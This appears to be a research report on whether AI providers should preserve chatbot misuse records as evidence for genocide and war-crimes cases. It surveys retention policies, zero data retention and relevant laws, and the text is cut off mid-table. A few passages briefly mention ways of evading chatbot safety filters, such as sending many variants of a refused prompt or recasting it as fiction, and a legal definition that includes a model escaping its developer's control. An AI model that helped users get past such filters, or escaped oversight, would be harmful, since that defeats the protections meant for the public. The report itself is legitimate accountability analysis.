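# Should AI providers preserve misuse records for international accountability?

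## The question, the courts and the kinds of evidence involved

Companies that run AI chatbots on their own servers record some of what users type and what the system returns. When someone uses a chatbot in a way that breaks the provider's rules or the law, the provider holds a misuse record: the prompts, the outputs, the account data, any safety flags and the decision to warn or ban the user. Usually nobody outside the company needs this record, but if the user was helping to commit genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, it may be the best surviving account of what the user asked for and got. The provider may delete it on schedule before any court asks for it. Existing law barely addresses whether providers should have to keep such records, for how long, and who should see them. Much of the argument draws on experience with social media platforms and telephone companies, and much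 of the rest consists of proposals.

A Canadian case unrelated to war or genocide shows how the problem can arise. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged an account, and the company banned it after human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had seen no credible and imminent plan for violence and had not told the police. About eight months after the ban, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then gave the police information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, so some record had survived. O'Leary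 did not say how much, or how long OpenAI keeps such material. The company found a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

In Tumbler Ridge a working police force took up the case at once, but atrocity cases move far more slowly. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM broadcast calls to exterminate the Tutsi. A United Nations tribunal gave its trial judgment against Ferdinand Nahimana, one of the people responsible for the station's programming, in December 2003, and the appeal judgment came in 2007. In Myanmar the army began its "clearance operations" against the Rohingya minority in August 2017. In 2018 the UN set up a body to collect the evidence. The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence in January 2020 and gave judgment in November 2026. A provider that banned an account in August 2017 and kept its data for 30 days would have deleted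 the data by the end of September, before any of those bodies could have asked for it.

### A hypothetical case

In this invented case, an armed group is fighting a government in a country with a vulnerable minority. The group's media officer opens an account with a hosted chatbot and uses it to sort a list of names and to draft radio broadcasts that urge listeners to attack the minority. The provider's safety system flags the account, a reviewer bans it, and a 30-day deletion period begins. Nobody has asked for the data, and nobody outside the company knows that it exists.

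Suppose the broadcasts go out and killings follow. Listeners may have recorded the broadcasts, so investigators can probably prove what was said. They would know much less about the drafting, such as whether the officer asked for stronger wording or mentioned a commander's instructions, what the officer wrote about the purpose of the list, and which internet connection the account used. Copies of the chats may survive on the officer's phone or laptop. If not, the provider has the only copy, and the time limit for keeping it began to run when the provider banned the account.

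### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines genocide as any of five acts, including killing and the forcible transfer of children, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. It defines crimes against humanity as acts such as murder, torture, deportation or persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that the perpetrator knows about. War crimes are serious violations of the laws of war, such as deliberately attacking civilians, that are linked to an armed conflict. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) adopts these definitions and argues that they apply whatever tool the perpetrator uses.

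The media officer could also be charged with direct and public incitement to commit genocide. A person can be guilty of this even if no genocide follows. The speaker must call for genocidal acts, not just express hatred, and must have genocidal intent. The officer's exchange with the chatbot was private, so the broadcast would be the public act and the chat log would be evidence of the officer's intent. For a crime against humanity, the log might help show that the officer knew of a wider attack. For a war crime, it might help link the list of names to the fighting.

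Intent is usually the hardest part of genocide to prove because people who plan to destroy a group seldom say so where an investigator can find it. Courts can infer intent from circumstances, but the International Court of Justice requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. A few months before the Myanmar judgment, *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argued that the structure of this approach makes findings of genocide rare. In the earlier Bosnian case, the Court held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish genocide.

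The International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide, but the judges split 9 to 6, mainly over the proof of intent (Marko Milanovic, *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Milanovic thinks the majority kept the strict test in form but weighed the evidence more flexibly than the Court had before, as the dissenters also complained. Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) reports that the judges agreed a perpetrator may have other aims alongside genocidal intent, such as driving people out, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has a section on a network of military Facebook pages and considers anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors relevant to inferring intent.

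A private statement of purpose is valuable when fifteen judges can split like that over what to infer, because it leaves less to inference. But the media officer's prompts would be evidence only of the officer's own intent. A prosecutor would need more evidence to attribute that intent to the group's commanders or to a state that backs them.

Linkage evidence ties a particular person to a crime, as opposed to showing that the crime took place. Sometimes one item does both. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* recounts that Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany have all prosecuted fighters from Iraq or Syria for outrages on personal dignity, such as posing with mutilated bodies, and that each prosecution relied on footage from phones or social media. Those fighters appeared in the footage, but commanders rarely do. Wilmshurst and her co-authors expect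 the typical suspect at the International Criminal Court to be someone who orders or plans crimes at a middle or high level. They point out that digital tools can lengthen the chain between that person's conduct and the harm, but can also leave a retrievable trail of who did what.

The Facebook pages in Myanmar left such a trail. UN investigators studied 43 pages and concluded that they belonged to a military network. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the pages often shared creators, administrators and editors, and regularly carried posts from IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) that the military also used. The posts showed hatred of the Rohingya, but much of the evidence linking the pages to the army was non-content data, meaning information about accounts and connections. If chatbot records work the same way, which is an inference from social media and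 not yet settled, a provider that kept the officer's prompts but deleted the login history would have discarded a good part of the records' value as evidence.

### Who might want the record

International law leaves it first to states to investigate and prosecute these crimes. They can do so when the crime happened on their territory or, in many systems, when the suspect or victim is a national. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite a count of some 106 states that also provide for universal jurisdiction over at least one international crime, which allows their courts to try it wherever it happened and whoever committed it. In practice, many states want some connection, such as the suspect's presence in the country, and Swedish prosecutors need their government's approval before they charge someone over crimes abroad. So the first request for the media officer's chats might come years later from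 a country with no part in the conflict, because the officer had moved there.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can act only when states are unwilling or genuinely unable to do so. It has jurisdiction when the crime took place on the territory of a state that has accepted its authority, when the suspect is a national of such a state, or when the UN Security Council refers a situation to it. The Rome Statute allows it to try only natural persons, so it could not try an AI company or a chatbot. Employees who knowingly assist a crime could in principle face charges, but in most cases a provider would be involved only as a holder of evidence.

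In December 2025 the ICC's prosecutor published a policy on crimes that people commit or assist by digital means. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* explains that the policy does not widen the court's jurisdiction. In the policy, the prosecutor treats electronic information as central to investigations and recognizes that AI may facilitate international crimes, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). A mid-ranking media officer might still be too junior for the ICC, in which case a trial would be more likely in a national court.

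The International Court of Justice (ICJ), also in The Hague, is the UN's court for disputes between states. It cannot prosecute anyone, and only states can bring cases. The Gambia sued Myanmar there in 2019 under the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that defines and prohibits genocide, and tried separately to obtain Myanmar officials' records from Facebook. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026) notes that the case led to the first ICJ ruling to hold a state directly responsible for committing genocide. In the hypothetical case, the ICJ could not convict the media officer, but chats that showed a government directing the armed group might be important evidence in a case against that government.

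Investigative mechanisms collect evidence for all of these courts but do not hold trials. According to IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the UN Human Rights Council created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) to gather and analyze evidence of crimes committed there since 2011 and to prepare files for national, regional or international courts. Because a mechanism can start work before any court has a case, it is the most plausible early requester of records that are kept only briefly. Even so, the Council set up the IIMM about a year after the clearance operations began.

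### Keeping a record and showing it to someone

The law can treat retention, preservation, access and chain of custody separately, though disputes about AI logs often confuse them. Retention means that the provider routinely keeps a type of data for a set period, 30 days in the hypothetical case, whether or not anyone wants it. Preservation is an exception to deletion. Someone at the company marks the officer's account so that the deletion process skips it, and the data stay where they are, unseen by outsiders. Access begins when the provider shows or gives the data to somebody else, which needs its own legal basis. Chain of custody is the documented history of who held the data, when, and what they did with it. It has to begin no later than preservation, because a defense lawyer will ask what happened to the file during its years on the company's servers.

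After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's premier, Eby (2026), said police were pursuing orders to preserve potential evidence held by digital services, including AI companies. Such an order prevents deletion, but separate legal tests determine whether police may read the chats. The ICJ's order of January 2020 required Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence, and in 2026 the Court found that Myanmar had violated it, according to *ICJ*, the IIMM's page on the case. The order placed no duty on the companies whose servers held relevant data.

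The IIMM's practice shows that an institution can hold a large body of evidence while disclosing little of it. It gave both sides in the Myanmar case nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements and a few other documents, which it describes as a small portion of its relevant evidence. It shares information only with the consent of those who provided it and after checking that disclosure will put nobody at risk, and it redacts identities where necessary.

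A duty to keep a record is therefore separate from a duty to disclose it. Lawmakers could require AI providers to preserve the media officer's chats but forbid their release without a court's approval. Keeping the two duties separate depends on law and good security. A hostile government or a thief could obtain preserved data but not deleted data, so many objections to disclosure also apply to preservation.

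### The possible answers

Five broad answers are available, and they would treat the media officer's account differently.

- With no duty, providers decide for themselves what to keep, within whatever other law applies to them. The officer's chats disappear on day 30 unless the company chooses otherwise.
- With preservation on request, a provider must stop deletion once a court, a police force or perhaps an investigative mechanism asks. Someone would have to learn of the account and ask within the 30 days.
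- With trigger-based preservation, a defined event such as a ban for violent misuse obliges the provider to set aside the data linked to it. The officer's record survives without any outside request, provided that the safety system caught the account in the first place.
- With an independent archive, the provider transfers the record to a separate institution, which stores it and controls access under its own rules. The record would then outlast a change of policy at the company, or its bankruptcy.
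- With blanket retention, providers keep all users' data for a long period, without suspicion of anyone in particular. The officer's chats survive, as do those of any accomplice whom the safety system missed and of every other user.

Some of these can work together. For example, an independent archive needs a rule about which records enter it, and a trigger could serve as that rule.

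## What AI providers record, how long they keep it, and what the law already requires

A duty to preserve records can apply only to what a provider has recorded. Providers record a great deal about people who use ordinary consumer accounts, but they may hold almost nothing about a ministry that runs the same model under a special contract. An atrocity investigator could need evidence about either kind of user.

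### What a misuse record contains

The conversation is the most important part of the record. The media officer's prompts are the officer's own words, or words the officer chose to paste in, and they could show what the officer wanted the broadcasts to achieve. An investigator with a recording of a broadcast could compare it with the chatbot's outputs. A close match would tie the account to the broadcast, while a poor match might mean that the officer rewrote the text or took it from somewhere else. Refusals are useful too. If the chatbot declined to write a call for killing and the officer then presented the same request as fiction, the sequence would suggest that the officer understood what the original request meant.

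System instructions are text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. If the armed group had built its own application on a provider's model and configured it to write in the station's style, the instructions would be evidence against whoever wrote them, perhaps someone senior to the officer. Providers often replace their models, so an expert explaining an output needs to know which version produced it. Even the same version can produce different text from the same prompt, so nobody can reliably regenerate a lost output.

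Tool-call logs record the actions the system took for the user, such as searching the web or running code. If the chatbot wrote and ran a program to sort the officer's list of names by religion or home village, the log would show the criterion even if the officer never explained it. The uploaded file would contain the list itself and possibly hidden data about its author and date. If the list was copied from a state registry, it could lead investigators to the official who supplied it.

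Providers also collect non-content data. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction histories, and it logs IP addresses, device identifiers, time zones and times of access. A user can give a false name, but a payment card usually leads to a bank that has checked someone's identity. IP addresses and login times could place the officer at the group's headquarters, much as shared IP addresses helped connect Facebook pages to Myanmar's army. But they only identify a connection, so if several people share an office computer, it may remain unclear who was using it.

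The provider's own safety staff and systems generate the rest. A safety classifier is a program that scores prompts and outputs for signs of forbidden use. Its scores show when the system flagged a problem and what kind, but a historian's question about RTLM's broadcasts might also score high. Reviewer notes and the ban decision show what a person at the company understood at the time. OpenAI relied on this kind of judgment to defend its silence in the Tumbler Ridge case. An employee's opinion is much weaker evidence of the user's intent than the user's own words, so a prosecutor who received the notes without the chats would have little evidence of intent.

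### How long providers keep it

A saved ChatGPT conversation stays on the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. For safety reasons, the company can also hold on to temporary chats for as long as 30 days, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. In its privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to keep a banned account's data for longer to protect its services from fraud and abuse, but does not say how long. An outsider therefore could not tell from the policy whether the media officer's chats would last for years or disappear within weeks.

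Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps flagged prompts and outputs from consumer accounts for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* page. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same periods for business customers. Both periods are maximums, so the company could delete the records earlier without breaking its policy. It also reserves the right to keep chats for longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to combat violations.

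Two years is short compared with how long atrocity cases take. If a provider with Anthropic's retention periods had flagged an account in Myanmar in August 2017 and made no exception, it would have deleted the chats by August 2019, five months before the ICJ's preservation order. The scores could have survived until August 2024, more than two years before the judgment. With only the scores, the provider could have shown that its system flagged something in 2017, but not what the user wrote.

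Business customers often reach the same models through an API, a connection that lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days by default, and the logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (June 2025) mentioned only legal requirements as an exception for API logs. The wording about harm to third parties would give OpenAI a clear basis for keeping the officer's prompts, but someone at the company would have to think of using it.

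The API creates another gap. Suppose the officer used a translation app that a small company had built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would see traffic from the app company's account, while the officer's name, payment details and IP address might exist only at the app company, under whatever retention policy it had. An investigator might need both companies' records to connect the words to a person.

Other developers' retention periods vary widely. Under Google's 2025 privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot, the company deleted saved chats after 18 months unless the user chose otherwise, and temporary chats after 72 hours. It kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years but disconnected them from the user's account, which would remove most of their value as linkage evidence. That year, Microsoft kept consumer Copilot conversations for 18 months by default and abuse-monitoring data from its Azure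 OpenAI business service for up to 30 days. The Chinese developer DeepSeek stated in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored personal data in China for as long as it needed to, with no fixed period. Any of the three may have changed its terms since.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, compared the policies of six American developers as of May 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that some developers kept chat data indefinitely and that the policies often lacked essential information. The rules for a single product could also be spread across several documents, with at least six covering OpenAI's consumer chats. Investigators who want to know whether a record still exists may have to ask the provider, which reveals their interest in the account.

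The table sets out the current periods at the two companies with the most detailed published rules.

| Product | Ordinary use | Flagged or banned use | Date of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, saved ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | May keep longer, no period given | September 10, 2026 |
| OpenAI, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | May keep longer, no period given | September 10, 2026 |
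| OpenAI, API abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Undated |
| Anthropic, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Undated |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Chats up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Undated |

### Zero data retention

Some business customers do not want the provider to keep anything. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not store an approved customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to want this, but it also leaves nothing for a later court order to preserve. When a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep user content for a copyright case, the order did not affect these customers.

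OpenAI still keeps some data under zero retention. It scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected ones for manual review. Some features of its API store data too. OpenAI also keeps administrative logs, which it describes as records of events such as changes to users, projects and access keys, separate from the content of requests. In the hypothetical case, these logs might show who set up the armed group's account and when, but not what anyone asked.

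OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for certain models from a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. An honest customer, such as a bank, would want that notice, but it would also alert a customer planning a crime, who could then switch providers.

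In 2026 the two companies moved in different directions on zero retention, for reasons unrelated to war crimes. From June 9 Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including for customers who had previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a system that doesn't retain the requests cannot detect the pattern. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. When the safety system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

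Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and feared losing business to competitors that did not adopt it. Anthropic later partly relaxed the rule, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a replacement that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose list the company last extended on November 9, 2026, still sets the default minimum retention period at 30 days. Until the new system is ready, however, eligible business customers can temporarily use zero retention for internal applications.

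OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI learns the type and severity of suspected misuse but doesn't see the text, even when the system flags it, unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal or investigation. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

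These designs protect confidential data well and detect some kinds of misuse, but they make accountability harder because the customer holds the only readable copy of the evidence. That is fine if the customer is a hospital and the wrongdoer is one of its employees, but not if the customer is the army or ministry under investigation. After Myanmar's breach of the ICJ's order, it would be unwise to rely on a suspect state's cooperation. For some customers, OpenAI may instead keep content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise, so a legal demand might still reach that content.

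### Uses that leave the developer with no record

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the model. DeepSeek does this with its main models. If the media officer in the hypothetical case had run one on a laptop, the developer would have received no prompts and had no account to ban and no records to preserve. Any log would be on the laptop, and investigators would have to seize it. A duty on providers to preserve records might push careful perpetrators toward such models. How many would switch is unknown, and the officer was careless enough to use a hosted service.

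Many people use downloadable models through a hosting company, which can keep logs as any other provider can. A preservation rule that covered only model developers would miss these companies. It could also miss records from closed models that customers use through a large cloud service. Anthropic states that when a customer uses one of its most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's equivalent, the retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's environment. A request sent only to Anthropic might therefore not reach the company that holds the records.

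On-premises systems run on the customer's machines, and classified government systems often run on networks not connected to the public internet. Unless the contract gives the developer access, the developer may never learn what users asked, and any record depends on the government's own rules. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that US agencies that fail to create records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight. This may be the most serious gap when the suspected perpetrator is a state, since states can afford private deployments and have strong reasons to want them.

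### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A dispute over Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, shows how little a provider may be able to find out about a military customer. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm civilians. That August, *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *When Data Retention Kills Civilians* (Katsoni, 2026) recounts press reports that much of the data was on servers in the Netherlands and Ireland, and that intelligence work based on it contributed to unlawful detentions and to targeting decisions that led to civilian deaths.

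Microsoft qualified its position in May by saying that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on government clouds that other companies supplied. It opened another review after the August reports. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content because of the company's privacy commitments. They had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

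Those records were enough to support parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific subscriptions and services, including some cloud storage and AI products, but it did not end all its work for the ministry. The evidence had probably left the Netherlands by then. *The Guardian*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the unit had transferred the data out of the country within days of the August article.

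The main allegation concerned stored phone calls, so the case offers only limited evidence about chatbot logs. It shows that non-content data, here mostly billing and storage records, can establish that a customer used a service heavily and where, and can justify cutting the customer off. Those records could not establish what was in the recordings or whether anyone had used a particular call to choose a target, which a war crimes prosecutor would have to prove. Under an ordinary API contract, a provider could have reviewed 30 days of prompts. With zero retention or customer-held keys, it would have had to rely mostly on non-content data, as Microsoft did. A preservation duty on cloud providers would have had to take effect before the first newspaper report, or the customer could have removed the files.

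### Duties that already exist

Several laws require companies to keep records that resemble the ones in the hypothetical case. Most would miss the media officer's account.

Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a US federal, state or local authority can require a provider of communication or remote computing services to preserve the records it already has while the authority seeks a court order or other legal process. No judge has to approve the request. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and the authority can renew the request for another 90. If the provider were American and an FBI agent sent a letter within the 30 days, the officer's chats would probably survive, although courts have not settled how the statute's categories of provider apply to chatbots. The ICC's prosecutor and the investigative mechanism for Myanmar are not governmental entities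 under the statute, so they would need an American authority to act for them. Someone would also have to know about the account in time, and even 180 days is short for a genocide case.

A US provider that becomes aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The law treats the report itself as a request to preserve its contents, so nobody outside the company has to ask. In 2024 Congress lengthened the preservation period from 90 days to one year. The reporting duty is also why OpenAI keeps suspected images even under zero data retention. Trigger-based preservation therefore already works for one type of crime, and it overrides the strictest privacy arrangement that providers sell. It would not cover the officer's chats, which contain no such material. Extending it to incitement would be hard, because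 an image of child sexual abuse is usually illegal regardless of who holds it or why, while a violent radio script could be evidence of genocide or part of a history lesson.

A comparable EU regulation from 2021 requires hosting services to preserve terrorist content and related data for six months after removing the content, partly so that police and prosecutors can use them. The regulation covers services that spread users' material to the public, so a private exchange with a chatbot probably falls outside it, even if the user later broadcasts the result.

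The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to record events automatically, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as recruitment, policing and border control. A general chatbot that helps someone write radio scripts would not clearly fall into it. The rule has not yet taken effect, and in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

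Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under the Act to track, document and report serious incidents, including those that lead indirectly to a person's death. A lawyer could argue that killings after the officer's broadcasts qualify. Another could respond that a chatbot doing what a malicious user asked is not an "incident" in the Act's sense, and no court has ruled on this. The provider would also have to learn that its banned user had written the broadcasts. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, much longer than the maximum time Anthropic keeps flagged chats. But a company might document an incident in a summary and let the chats be deleted on schedule.

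American states have begun to regulate the same developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, and in which the model gave expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carried out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A massacre could easily pass the casualty threshold, but using a chatbot to write propaganda for it would not meet any of the conditions about the model's role. The law does not require developers to keep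 users' chats. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Federal policy may limit what states can add. In the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memorandum, the Attorney General quoted the president's complaint that state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork of 50 regimes.

The closest match is China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the user, for example by restricting or ending the service, keep the relevant records, and report to the authorities. This is trigger-based preservation, and it covers illegal activity in general. It would apply to the officer's account if the officer used a service offered to the public in mainland China. It is less clear whether it would apply to a Chinese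 company's service for users abroad. Because the provider must also report the violation, the record goes to the government as soon as the provider finds it, without review by an independent court. For an investigator of crimes by that government or its allies, this could be worse than deletion.

### The Justice Department memorandum

On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence." These programs are companies' internal systems for preventing and detecting crime, and their quality can influence whether prosecutors charge a company. The department issued the guidance with a task force that coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*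 (Dille, 2026) had described the task force a month earlier.

The DOJ has told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026). The Attorney General gave zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should test, by asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the particular use and whether the company kept other evidence. Prosecutors should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

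Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memorandum creates no new legal obligation and prescribes no recordkeeping procedure. A company can still choose zero retention, but it now has a reason to write down why and to keep its own copy of what its AI agents did, because it may have to justify the choice to a prosecutor deciding whether to charge it. How prosecutors will treat a company that chose zero retention to comply with a privacy law is an open question, which Robinson lists among the points to watch.

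The memorandum would do little about the media officer, because an armed group has no compliance program for American prosecutors to assess. The provider would face these questions only if it came under investigation itself, for instance on suspicion that its employees had knowingly helped the group. The memorandum is more likely to affect ordinary corporate customers, including the app companies and contractors through which someone like the officer might reach a model. If some of them keep logs because they fear a prosecutor's questions, more records will exist, but each company will still decide how long to keep them.

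## How open-source investigators collect and preserve evidence, and why AI logs escape them

Investigators of atrocities usually lack the power to demand a company's records, so they use publicly accessible information, such as posts, videos and satellite images. They can conduct these open-source investigations from abroad, while the crimes are still going on and without permission from the government they suspect. Such evidence has supported an arrest warrant at the ICC. But the method works only with public material, and conversations with chatbots are normally private.

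The best-known manual for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. An advance version came out in 2020, and OHCHR's edition followed in 2022, the year ChatGPT launched. There seems to have been no revision or supplement on generative AI since. The advance version has a fake satellite image made with an AI program on its cover, and it includes a warning to investigators about manipulated material as a threat to evidence. AI companies' records fall outside the protocol's scope because they are not public.

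### Six phases of an investigation

Suppose the armed group in the hypothetical case posts clips of its broadcasts on social media, and an investigator abroad searches for them. The Protocol divides such an investigation into six phases, which investigators often repeat as new leads come in.

The investigator begins with online inquiry, which combines searching for new material with monitoring accounts already known to matter. Before searching, the investigator writes down the question, the established facts, the assumptions and the gaps, then logs the search terms and the path to each useful result. For monitoring, the investigator keeps a list of accounts, with the reason for watching each one, who watches it and how often. The usual problem is bias, because search engines return different results depending on the user's location and history, and people who incite violence often use coded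 language that outsiders don't recognize. A keyword list without the local slang for the minority could miss the worst clips.

To decide whether to save a clip, the investigator makes a preliminary assessment of whether it is relevant, seems reliable and is safe to download, and of what legal duties would come with holding it. The investigator should also record why it seemed relevant. Early in a case nobody knows what will matter, so people tend to save too much. They can also wait too long, so an investigator who expects a clip to disappear should save the best available version at once and check it afterwards.

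Collecting online evidence means taking possession of a copy. For use in court, the Protocol requires at least the web address, the page's source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. Ideally, the investigator also saves the video file, its metadata (such as the upload time and the uploader's user number), the surrounding comments and a hash. A log records who made the copy, when, from which IP address and under what online identity. A hurried investigator may take only a screenshot, which shows what the page looked like but lacks data that could help authenticate it. An inaccurate computer clock can also put the wrong time on the records.

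In the preservation phase, the investigator stores an untouched original and works only on copies. This differs from the preservation duty proposed for AI providers. The usual advice is to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy elsewhere. The investigator also logs every transfer of the original in the chain-of-custody record. Disks fail and file formats become obsolete, so in a case that may last decades, someone has to keep checking the files and moving them to newer equipment. Deleting part of a collection without recording what was deleted and why can also cause problems in court.

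To verify a piece of evidence, investigators look at the uploader's history, examine the file for signs of editing, and compare its content with independent facts. Matching a hill or a building to satellite images can establish where someone filmed a video, and shadow length can suggest the time of day. A radio clip offers fewer clues of this kind. Platforms often strip the original metadata when they convert an upload, and the earliest copy online may have circulated in private messages first. Several reports that seem to confirm each other may all come from one mistaken post.

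In the analysis phase, the investigator connects the items, for instance by mapping the clips against reported killings or working out who in the group takes orders from whom. The final report should explain the methods and acknowledge the gaps. Software that sorts or translates a large collection can introduce biases, and analysts may be tempted to claim more than the material supports. Good analysis might show that a broadcast named a village shortly before an attack on it, but the instructions behind the script would probably remain unknown.

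### Security, minimization and consent

Under the Protocol's security rules, investigators should assume that the people under investigation may be watching. They should hide their identity and purpose online, avoid using personal accounts, and use separate online identities for separate cases. They may look at public pages under a false name, but they should not use one to enter a private group or trick someone into talking, which may be illegal and can taint the evidence.

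The minimization rule, which comes from EU data protection law, allows investigators to collect an item only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose and keep the collection proportionate. It favors choosing items one by one over downloading in bulk. Under a separate principle, investigators should also avoid collecting too little, because online material can vanish. These rules are for investigators, not companies, but a provider that followed the same reasoning would choose trigger-based preservation over blanket retention.

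Under the Protocol, analysts should include personally identifiable information in their reports only if the people involved have consented and the information serves a direct investigative purpose. Read literally, this would let a suspect block a report by refusing consent, which can't be the intention. The rule makes more sense for victims, witnesses and bystanders. Publishing a clip may also require permission from the person who filmed it, who isn't always the person who posted it.

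### Evidence that disappears before anyone saves it

All of this work depends on the material still being online when investigators look for it. Platforms have good reasons to remove violent posts, and they increasingly automate the removal. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (September 2020) reports that YouTube took down about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of that year. Automated systems flagged 93.4 percent of them, and about half of those came down before any user had seen them. Many of the removed videos had nothing to do with war. Some 37 percent were spam, misleading or scams, while 11.4 percent were violent or graphic. In the same period Facebook removed 25.5 million pieces of graphic violence, and its systems had flagged 99 percent before users reported them.

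Some filters work even earlier, blocking files at upload before outsiders can save them. A group of technology companies shares a database of hashes of terrorist material, which members can use to block matching files in this way. The database held more than 300,000 entries in July 2020.

Two organizations have measured how much material disappears after investigators find it. In April 2020, Human Rights Watch tried to open the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube links in its reports from January 2007 to February 2020. Mnemonic, a nonprofit that runs the Syrian Archive and the Yemeni Archive, compared its saved copies with what was still online in June 2020.

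| Collection | Items | No longer available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, links in reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
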